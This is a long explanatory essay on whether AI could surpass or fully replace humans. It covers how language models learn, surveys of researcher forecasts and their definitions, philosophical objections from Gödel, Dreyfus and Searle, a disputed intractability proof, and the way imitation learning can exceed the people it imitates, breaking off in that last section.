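# Whether AI will surpass humans at everything, and what fully replacing a human would require

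## What the claim says and how it has been defined

The claim is that machines could come to do everything people do, and do it better, including composing music, writing fiction and comforting someone in grief. This is a claim about ability, so a person can accept it and still expect people to go on composing, or think that nobody should leave a machine to comfort a bereaved friend. A stronger version is complete replacement, in which a system takes over everything a given person does in a role, with no human doing the parts it can't.

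### How current AI systems learn

Most of the present argument concerns language models, which are AI systems that engineers train to predict text. Software first cuts the text into short pieces, each a word or part of a word. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and at every point in a text it assigns a probability to each piece that could come next. During training, an algorithm calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that did come next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one in two, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The algorithm then adjusts all the numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats the process over trillions of pieces. The usual explanation of how this produces a system that can answer questions and write stories is that predicting text well requires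 keeping track of what the text describes. For example, predicting the last page of a detective novel well takes some record of who was in the house.

Next-word prediction on human writing is a form of imitation learning, which means training a system to reproduce what people wrote or did. Developers also use imitation learning on a smaller scale, by training a model on good answers that people wrote to typical requests.

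In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts at a problem, each attempt gets a score, and the algorithm makes the steps in the high-scoring attempts more probable. This requires no human examples to copy, but it does require a way to score attempts. A short program can do that for chess or arithmetic. No such program exists for short stories, so developers often train a second model to predict how people would rate a text and use its predictions as the score. Companies usually train modern language models by imitation first and then by reinforcement learning.

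Researchers measure how capable AI models are with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, grades software tasks by how long they take a human expert and then finds the length at which a model succeeds with a given frequency. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) cites METR's figure for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026, which was 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success. This means the model completed about four in five software tasks that would take a human expert roughly that long. The figure is limited as evidence for a claim about everything, because it covers only software and because failing one time in five would be a poor record for a surgeon.

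### Earlier forms of the claim

In 1843, Ada Lovelace raised the idea that a machine could compose music. She did so in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. If someone could express the relations between musical sounds in the engine's notation, she wrote, it "might compose elaborate and scientific pieces of music". She also wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", because it could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

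Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon, set a harder condition in his 1949 lecture *The Mind of Mechanical Man*. He would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet or composed a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of ...", and knew that it had done so. Jefferson required both the work and the feeling behind it, but readers can judge only the work from the page. A machine might write better sonnets than any person and still fail his test. Whether that failure would count against the claim depends on whether "everything people do" includes feeling things while they do it.

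Alan Turing replied the next year in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He argued that if the only way to prove a machine thinks is to be the machine, then nobody can prove that other people think either, though in practice everyone assumes they do. He imagined an examiner asking a sonnet writer why the poem says "a summer's day" and whether "a spring day" would do as well. He doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that answered such questions sensibly throughout.

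In the same paper, Turing replied to what he called "arguments from various disabilities". People who make these arguments accept that machines can do a good deal but claim that there is some X no machine will ever do. His examples of X included being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. Turing observed that people seldom offered reasons for such claims, and he suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had met, each of which was useful only for one narrow purpose. This is a good reply to an inference from past machines to all machines, but it gives no positive reason to think that a machine will do any particular X. It applies equally to an enthusiast who concludes from a run of recent successes that machines will do every remaining X.

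Turing also suggested a way around Lovelace's point, which was to build something like a child's mind and teach it, partly through rewards and punishments, so that not all of its abilities would have to come from explicit orders. Current AI systems are much closer to that proposal than to the Analytical Engine.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the strongest version of the claim its usual name, superintelligence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined the term as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest".

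### Better than whom, at what, and by what measure

"Better at everything" leaves three things unstated, and people who appear to disagree about machines have often just filled them in differently.

The difficulty of surpassing humans depends on which humans are meant. The average adult cannot write a fugue, so a system that writes a dull one already does better. Surpassing a working composer is harder, and surpassing the best composer alive is harder still. Humanity as a whole is a different kind of standard, since no single person could have produced all of modern medicine or the string quartet repertoire. According to a later survey team, the "high-level machine intelligence" in an early poll by Müller and Bostrom, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), had only to match a typical person in most professions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which polls experts and practised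 forecasters, sets its bar for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the professional who outperforms 90% of the others in the same occupation.

The range of tasks varies just as much. Some definitions cover only cognitive work, and one recent proposal divides that into ten abilities and scores each. The Forecasting Research Institute counts only mainly non-physical occupations, which excludes plumbing and most hands-on nursing. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked about "every task" but compared AI with "human workers", so the natural reading is all paid work, including physical work. Even that leaves out much of what people do, such as being a brother to someone or sitting up with a friend after a funeral, because nobody is employed to do it.

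The claim also depends on how performance is measured. A system can beat people on average quality and still be unusable because its worst results are very bad. It can also write an excellent story one time in ten, which helps only if somebody can pick it out. Only some definitions consider cost. Grace and colleagues required machines to be both better and cheaper than people, while the Forecasting Research Institute allows a system to cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

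Another pair of definitions comes from a small poll that the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes the poll in Romanian. The main definitions differ in nearly every column of the table.

| Term and source | Compared with | Tasks covered | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, Müller and Bostrom | A typical human | Most professions | At least as well |
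| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), Grace and colleagues | Human workers | Every task, minus any advantage of being human | Better and cheaper, without help |
| Full automation of labour (FAOL), Grace and colleagues | Human workers | Every occupation, minus any advantage of being human | Better and cheaper, without help |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | A professional at the 90th percentile | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better, at up to five times the cost of labour |
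| AGI, Cybernews poll in Playtech | A well-trained person | A wide range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones | At least as well |
| Superintelligence, Cybernews poll in Playtech | The best human experts | A wide range of intellectual fields | Considerably better |
| Superintelligence, Bostrom | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly better, at any cost |

None of these definitions quite matches the popular claim. HLMI and FAOL come closest and have the longest record of forecasts, so their exact wording is worth reading carefully.

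### What the surveys of AI researchers asked

The research group AI Impacts and its collaborators asked AI researchers very similar questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, they told respondents that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They also told respondents to "ignore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

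The definition of full automation of labour (FAOL) starts with a single occupation, which counts as fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". The same two instructions applied. FAOL is reached when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that such machines "could be built" for any occupation.

Both questions therefore exclude any advantage a person has simply by being human. A respondent who thinks that a defendant is entitled to human jurors, or a parishioner to a human priest, could still predict an early date for HLMI. This qualification is easy to miss. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the first report on the series, defines HLMI in its main text without the instruction to ignore human advantages, and the short glossary that AI Impacts published with the 2023 results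 also omits it. Anyone who knows the surveys from those summaries will take "every task" more literally than the people who answered the full questions.

The dates below are the years by which the pooled answers give a 50% chance.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

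The 2016 respondents had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and they made up 21% of the 1,634 authors whom the team contacted. By 2023 the team was drawing on six venues. The figures for 2024 come from Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site, which reports that the researchers ran the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. They sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people whom they had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio they also think that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues in question. (Some accounts, Portfolio's among them, give the 2022 date as 2059. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the report on the 2023 survey, put the difference down to small changes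 in code and data cleaning.)

Each of these years is calculated from the respondents' answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to the three points. The curve gives F_i(*t*), that person's probability of arrival by any year *t*. The pooled forecast is the average over all *n* respondents, (1/*n*) Σ F_i(*t*), and the headline date is the year in which this average reaches one half. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the pooling require judgement calls.

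The forecasts depend more than they should on how the question is asked. In 2023 the team gave some respondents a probability and asked for the year, and gave the others a year and asked for the probability. The two groups should agree, give or take sampling error, but the first put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. Forecasts also varied by region. In 2016 respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had taken it in North America expected it in 74. Facts about the technology can't explain a difference that large. These are informed guesses, and I would put more weight on the direction in which they have moved than on any single year. The HLMI date barely changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved thirteen years earlier in a single year, the year ChatGPT arrived, and another five years earlier in the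 next round.

### Why jobs come so much later than tasks

In the first three surveys, the forecast date for full automation of labour was more than sixty years after the date for HLMI, and in 2024 it was 56 years after. This gap is the oddest result in the series, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, if jobs consist of tasks.

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what caused the gap. If the two questions describe the same event, the gap is an effect of framing. They also note that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents were asked about four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through a surgeon's day may make people more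 cautious than thinking about "tasks" in the abstract. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues also guess from question testing that some people may have pictured physical work only when they read "occupation", and that some may have answered about adoption despite the instruction.

There is some reason to regard the later date as the outlier. The team also asked respondents what fraction of the way to human level their own research area had come during their time in it, and projected forward at that rate. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years from the direct question about HLMI and far from the 93 years for all occupations. But each projection covers only one research area, and it would miss anything that makes a job more than a collection of separate tasks. If jobs do involve something more, the respondents who answered about jobs picked up on a real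 difference, and the HLMI date is too early as a forecast of when people could be replaced at work. The surveys don't show which interpretation is correct.

Forecasts for particular tasks have also changed a good deal. In 2016 respondents expected a machine to write a bestselling book by 2049. In 2023 respondents gave AI at least an even chance of doing 33 of 39 tasks within ten years, including writing a New York Times fiction bestseller and producing a new song that listeners could not tell from the work of a star such as Taylor Swift. Asked that year which occupations would take longest to automate, they most often named computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media came fifth.

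The choice of computing looks doubtful now. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes staff at leading AI companies who hand core research tasks to teams of AI systems, and reports that some delegate all of their coding. It cites tentative extrapolations that AI systems will carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. It also reports that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. In 2016, respondents' estimates for automating the job of AI researcher ranged from 80 to 124 years depending on their region, and they expected surgeons to be replaced decades earlier. People who know a job well may see more clearly what is hard about it, or they may overestimate how hard it is.

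### Narrower questions and other respondents

Stricter definitions do not always produce later forecasts, so the dates cannot be used to rank the thresholds by difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI is easier to meet than HLMI in almost every respect. It leaves out physical occupations, lets the system fail to beat the professional on a tenth of the tasks, and allows it to cost more than a person. Yet in the institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, eight years after the HLMI date in the 2024 survey. The median among superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, was 2047.

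The question itself is part of the explanation. The institute asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of its own panel will agree that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. The median year of 2050 assumes that this happens, with a quarter of the probability falling before 2039 and three quarters before 2065. Without that assumption, the median is the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which is somewhere between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is rough because it treats the panel's medians as one person's beliefs, but it moves the forecast later and widens the disagreement with the HLMI surveys. A footnote in the same report also describes AGI differently, as a system that outperforms the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a good deal harder than beating the 90th percentile.

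The panel's short-range forecasts may prove too low. Its median expert expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour software tasks at 80% success by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. The Mythos figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes appeared before the survey closed.

In the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, according to Playtech, 22.3% said that AGI already exists and 3.9% said that it never will. Slightly over half said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, and the poll defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, without specifying how wide. Even so, about a fifth of these specialists said that AGI already exists, while the median estimate in another survey is 2050. The respondents mean different things by AGI, since differences in foresight can't easily explain that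 gap.

In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, polled 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 US adults, weighted to represent the country, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. Among staff, 91% expected AI to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, compared with 39% of the public (44% in a further poll in September). Staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by then, while American workers expected it to be able to do 28% of theirs. The two groups hardly differed about current AI, and TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each thought a current system could design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. When asked whether AI would ever do each of eight tasks, between 19% and 40% of the public said never,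 depending on the task, compared with at most 2% of staff.

It is hard to say how much weight the staff's answers deserve. They may be better informed, since IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese news report, mentions that they often try models before release and have larger budgets for using them. TecnoAndroid replies that if access explained the gap, the two groups should also disagree about current systems. It also notes the obvious conflict of interest in a company whose value depends on what people expect of AI. The staff's jobs also differ from most people's, with far less manual and service work. And 95% of these same employees expected Anthropic's headcount to grow within a year, so people can evidently expect a machine to do most of their present work and still expect their company to keep hiring.

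### Why a list of successes is not enough

The outcomes in all these forecasts require many things to be true at once, and people are bad at judging how likely that is. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines to surpass humans at every task, and full automation of labor (FAOL) requires the same for every occupation.

Suppose someone lists twenty domains, including composing, fiction, surgery and consolation, and gives machines a 95% chance of eventually surpassing people in each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that machines surpass people in all twenty is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With a hundred domains, it falls below 1%. Under the same assumption, 95% confidence in all twenty requires about 99.7% confidence in each.

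Now suppose that one underlying fact about machines settles all twenty domains. Then the chance of all twenty is 95%, the same as the chance of any one, even though the individual judgements have not changed. In an intermediate case, there is a 90% chance that some general method works everywhere, and if no such method exists, each domain has an independent 50% chance. Each domain still comes out at 95% (0.9 plus half of 0.1), and the chance of all twenty is very slightly above 90%. The chance of all twenty could also be zero, with each domain still at 95%, if machines are certain to fall short in exactly one domain and each is equally likely to be the one.

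Someone who gives every item on the list a 95% chance can therefore reasonably assign almost any probability to the whole list. That probability depends on how the domains are connected, which another success does not by itself settle. If a method that engineers developed for one kind of problem also works on a very different kind with little change, that is evidence of a common cause, whereas a purpose-built chess program provides no comparable evidence. Even so, anyone who claims that machines will surpass people at everything needs a general argument for why whatever allows a machine to do one of these things should allow it to do the rest.

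## Whether any human ability is out of a machine's reach in principle

One general argument is that the same organ, the brain, composes music, tells stories and comforts friends, so a machine that reproduced everything a brain does would have all these abilities. The philosopher David Chalmers broke this argument into premises in *The Singularity* (2010), so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can say which premise they think is false.

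### The argument from mechanism

In outline, the argument runs as follows.

1. The human brain is a physical system, and its parts interact according to physical laws.
2. Another physical system could reproduce what the brain does.
3. A system that reproduces what the brain does can do whatever a person can do.
4. So a machine could do whatever a person can do.

The third premise needs a small addition, because a surgeon has hands as well as a brain, and a machine would need some equivalent.

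Chalmers supports the second premise in two ways. The first is brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He reasons that microphysical processes can be simulated as closely as anyone likes, and that a close enough simulation of any machine's microphysics will behave as the machine does. In practice he has in mind a coarser simulation, neuron by neuron. He concludes that people will be able to emulate a brain within centuries and will then do it, unless disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops them. The result would be what he calls AI, a system at least as intelligent as an average human. The argument also covers any ability that at least one living person has, because engineers could choose whose brain to emulate.

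His second argument starts from evolution, which produced human-level intelligence without foresight. People can plan, so they should be able to produce it too, and much faster. This argument doesn't require anyone to copy a brain or even understand one.

Chalmers accepts that an opponent could attribute evolution's success in producing intelligence to enormous luck. Any species that wonders how it became intelligent must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether the odds were one in ten or one in a trillion. Human existence is therefore weak evidence about how difficult it is to produce human abilities, but it does show that a physical process can produce them, which is enough for a claim about what is possible in principle.

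A dualist can reject the first premise. If the mind is partly non-physical and influences what the brain does, a copy of the physical parts might behave differently from a person. This objection bears directly on the claim because it concerns whether machines could perform equally well. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he finds little evidence that anything non-physical affects behaviour. Even if consciousness helps to cause behaviour, he sees little reason to think a machine could not reproduce its role. He does not regard the question as entirely settled.

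### From equal to better

A perfect emulation of a composer is only as good as the composer, so emulation alone doesn't show that machines could do everything better. Chalmers concedes that it does not lead past human level by itself, since beyond a certain point greater accuracy only brings the copy closer to the original. To get further, engineers need what he calls an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning is his most relevant example, because engineers can usually improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

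Running on a computer would give an emulated brain some immediate advantages. An emulated violinist on hardware a hundred times faster than the brain would get a century of practice in a year. Chalmers does not count speed alone as intelligence, and speed would help less with anything that depends on other people's reactions, because audiences would still listen at the ordinary rate. An emulation could also be copied. If a writer produces an outstanding story once in every hundred attempts, and 300 copies each make one independent attempt, the chance of at least one outstanding story is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, though someone would still have to recognise it. Increasing memory and size is less straightforward. Hardware does not have to fit inside a skull, but adding neurons to an emulated brain would help only if someone knew how to connect them.

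Chalmers says it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper limit on intelligence. The case looks stronger for an ability such as composing, since natural selection favoured survival and reproduction and never directly favoured writing good string quartets. Chalmers also thinks it unlikely that humans are at a local maximum, where every small change makes things worse, because a mind can vary in so many ways and because a designer, unlike evolution, can jump straight to a quite different design.

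Unlike the argument for equality, this step from equal to better assumes that intelligence is a single quantity that people can compare across very different systems. Chalmers shows how to drop that assumption. If systems with more of some capacity G, such as programming ability, can build systems with proportionately more again, G will keep growing. Another capacity H, which people care about for its own sake, will grow too if large enough increases in G always bring some increase in H, or if G brings a greater ability to *build* systems that have H.

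A claim about everything requires H to stand for each human ability in turn, and Chalmers calls it a substantive open question how far these abilities correlate with intelligence. He suggests that intelligence might correlate well with the ability to calculate but less well with wisdom. This is a serious gap. An emulated brain would have every ability of the original because it copies the whole brain, but nothing similar guarantees that a system that surpasses humans at programming will also surpass them at consoling people.

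Chalmers relies most on a further assumption, the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense probably needs something like the first pattern. The popular claim could be true under the second, because it requires machines to be better than people but not vastly better.

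People can already do some tasks as well as they can be done. Any careful adult can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a machine can only match that. A machine can still beat people on price, which counts under definitions that include cost, such as the one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose both argued that human reasoning exceeds what any computer can do. They relied on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. Suppose a formal system F includes basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G(F) that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". F cannot prove G(F), so G(F) is true.

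Lucas argued in 1961 that a human mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G(F) is true, and can therefore do something that a computer limited to F cannot. Since the same reasoning applies to the formal system describing any such computer, he concluded that none of them is equivalent to a human mind.

Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and a computer can prove that conditional as well as a person can. To assert G(F) itself, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Claiming to know this may be reasonable for the standard axioms of arithmetic. But a system that captured everything a mathematician could ever come to accept would be vast, and nobody could certify that it contained no contradiction. People do hold contradictory beliefs, and *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) lists Turing and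 the logician Solomon Feferman among those who worried that claims of this kind assume human infallibility. Gödel himself concluded more cautiously that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that the mind can never solve. A person who accepts the second option can also accept that the mind is a machine.

This objection does concern performance, since it implies that computers will never recognise some mathematical truths that people can. Penrose proposed that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers points out that the brain would still be a mechanical system, and that engineers might build an artificial device that used the same processes. If Penrose is right, computers as they now exist cannot match everything human mathematicians do, but he has given no reason to think that no machine could.

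### Skills without rules and systems without models

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that people rely on skills and a feel for situations that nobody can turn into explicit rules. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and a complete list of instructions would not help a beginner much. At the time, AI researchers mostly built programs by hand, out of symbols and rules for manipulating them, and Dreyfus concluded that such programs would never match human skill.

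That objection is about performance, but it applies only to one way of building machines. According to Chalmers, Dreyfus allowed that the brain could still be a mechanical system that works through subsymbolic processes, such as those in a network of simple connected units. Current language models are networks of this general kind, and nobody writes down the rules they follow. Dreyfus may well have been right about the programs of 1972, and the later shift to systems that learn fits his diagnosis. One could still object that some skills can only be learned with a body. That would be a reason to give the machine a body, and how well robots now use theirs is a practical matter.

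In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith dispute the second premise, that another physical system could reproduce what the brain does. They regard the brain as a kind of complex system that no mathematical model can adequately capture. A computer can run only what somebody can express mathematically, so on their view no computer will ever match human intelligence. Like Dreyfus, they therefore deny that a machine could perform as well as a person. They also apply the argument to language, where the meaning of a remark can depend on almost anything in the situation.

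Their argument would be strong if a machine had to predict what a particular brain will do next. Small errors grow so fast in a weather simulation that it diverges from the real weather within weeks, yet it goes on producing realistic weather. Similarly, a machine that replaced a composer would only have to write a symphony as good as the one she was about to write, and there may be a great many of those.

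People can also make things they cannot model. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023), in *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism*, argue that under certain conditions complexity makes it impossible to explain a higher-level phenomenon in terms of its physical parts, even if only those parts exist. If they are right, scientists might never be able to fully explain a brain, or perhaps even an artificial system that equalled one. But building such a system is a different task from explaining it, so the lack of a good model does not rule out building one, though this does not show that it is feasible.

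### Behaviour without understanding

John Searle raised a different type of objection in 1980, arguing that running the right program is not enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and the man follows the instructions and passes out answers that a native speaker could have written. Searle argued that the man still understands no Chinese, although he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program.

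Critics have long replied that the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the book, and not to the man alone. Chalmers takes the related view that a system that duplicated the brain's internal computational structure as well as its outputs would duplicate the important aspects of the mind. His view leaves open whether a system that produced the right answers by a quite different internal process would understand anything.

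The dispute matters less here than its fame suggests, because the thought experiment assumes that the machine's answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's. Searle denies that the machine has an equal inner life, but his argument gives no reason to expect worse performance. Chalmers therefore sets the objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. Searle's point does matter if understanding or feeling is part of what someone wants. For example, a widow who wants sympathy, rather than correct advice about probate, may need somebody who can actually feel it.

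### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make the most technical objection in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that human cognition is a form of computation, and so that a machine could reproduce it in principle. But they claim to prove that nobody can obtain such a machine by learning from human behaviour in any realistic amount of time.

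They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and any learning method that anyone might ever invent. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D*, each consisting of a situation *s* and something a human might do in it. A situation is a string of at most *n* binary digits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B_s* is the set of those that a human might display in situation *s*. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that meets this condition:

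Pr[A(*s*) ∈ *B_s*] ≥ |*B_s*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by picking a behaviour at random. The program only has to beat chance by the extra term ε(*n*), which can be very small, provided that it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Dr Ingenia doesn't have to produce such a program every time, only with a probability that meets the same kind of minimum.

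A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. For intractable problems the time grows much faster, and all but small cases would need astronomical resources. The proof links Dr Ingenia's problem to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that Shuichi Hirahara had earlier shown to be intractable. In Perfect-vs-Chance, someone receives examples, each labelled 0 or 1, and must decide whether some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

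Suppose a fast learning method for Dr Ingenia's problem existed. Anyone could run it on the labelled examples, test the resulting program on fresh ones, repeat this several times and keep the best result. If that program did better than guessing, the labels would have to be predictable, and if it didn't, they would almost certainly be unpredictable. This procedure would quickly solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which Hirahara's result rules out. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore conclude that the fast learning method cannot exist. They add that AI systems built in the near future will be at best "decoys", however impressive they look, and that building one human capacity at a time would not avoid the problem.

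In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) found a gap in this reasoning. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce *D* as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof lets *D* be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. In some of these distributions, a cryptographic function generates the labels, and cryptographers design such functions so that nobody can learn to predict their outputs. A method might learn human behaviour well but fail completely on those distributions. It then could not be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and the proof would not reach its contradiction.

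Guerzhoy points out that the proof uses no facts about people, so one could replace human behaviour throughout with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by what they show. The same steps would then prove that no program can feasibly learn to label those photographs, though programs have done so since 2012, or even to tell dark images from light ones. The argument establishes only that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

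Someone might try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes the hard cases. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, because their working memory is too small. If they write down the intermediate steps, those steps can go into the training data and may make learning much easier, while removing them makes the problem hard but artificial. He does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. A sound proof either way would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has, and would have to take account of the built-in tendencies that help particular learning methods with particular kinds of data.

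His criticism seems to defeat the proof as it stands, though learning human behaviour may still turn out to be infeasible. Even a sound proof would only concern whether machines can resemble people, and a machine can match or surpass people at a task without resembling them. The best chess programs beat people while often choosing moves that no human would.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is an intractable problem, then either an exponentially unlikely event happened or problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable are tractable. This argument works well against the claim that no feasible process could create human abilities. It works less well against van Rooij and colleagues, because their theorem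 is about learning from recorded human behaviour, and evolution had no such records to learn from.

### What is possible and what present methods can reach

Many well-known sceptics about AI accept that some machine could equal a person, and doubt only that the current kind will. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, holds that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, but he recommended a different path in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. On Guerzhoy's reading, he argued there that human-level ability requires a world model (an internal representation of how the world works) and that language models lack one.

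Guerzhoy classifies LeCun's objection as one about learning. Mathematical results suggest that a large enough neural network could represent a world model, so the disagreement is about whether training on text alone would ever produce one. Predicting text well requires some record of what the text describes, but a patchy record might be enough for most text. The model would then fail where its training text gives little guidance. Researchers can investigate this by testing models on unfamiliar physical situations, so it is an easier question to study than whether the man in Searle's Chinese room understands Chinese.

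Other critics argue from efficiency. *Should universities gain greater control over AI research*, from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, quotes the view that people get the same results with far less training and computing power, and that researchers who only optimise language models "will never get there". People's greater efficiency is a reason to look for better methods, but a less efficient method could still succeed. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, goes further and argues that current neural networks cannot produce artificial general intelligence (AGI) at any scale, because they lack the structure that intelligence requires. His case is mostly conceptual and rests on a contested account of what intelligence is. Yet he also outlines what a genuinely intelligent machine would need.

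AI researchers were similarly divided in the Cybernews poll, where far more thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough than thought it would never arrive. A specialist can therefore agree with LeCun about language models and still accept the claim about machines in general. If progress with language models stopped now, that would be strong evidence against forecasts that AGI will arrive soon, but almost no evidence against Chalmers's premises.

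Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many arguments against language models amount to a claim about learning, even when they appear to be about something deeper. The claim is that a computer could have a given ability and a neural network could represent it, but no feasible amount of data would teach it. For language models, most of that data is text written by people.

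## Whether learning from people limits a system to human level

A pupil who learned only by copying a teacher's answers would copy the mistakes too, and would have no obvious way to become better than the teacher. Language models start by learning to imitate enormous amounts of text written by people, so one might expect them to level off at about the ability of the writers, however much text engineers collect.

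Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of this. In their setting, *k* experts answer questions, and each is equally likely to have written any given answer in the training data. A perfect imitator gives each possible answer with the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected score R is the average of theirs:

R(model) = (1/*k*) Σ R(expert *i*)

An average can't exceed its largest term, so the imitator never beats the best expert. The proof assumes that the model picks each answer with the probability it has learned for it, and that all the experts write equally often about everything, but neither has to be true in practice.

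### Five ways to beat the people one imitates

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, sets out five mechanisms: noise, specialisation, interpolation, priors and tacit knowledge.

Noise matters because different people make different mistakes. Suppose nine judges answer yes-or-no questions independently, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least five of them are, which has a probability of

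Σ C(9, *j*) × 0.7^*j* × 0.3^(9−*j*), for *j* from 5 to 9, or about 90%.

A model that always gives the most common answer in its training data therefore does much better than any of the judges. Developers can get this behavior by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, and near zero it almost always gives the most probable one.

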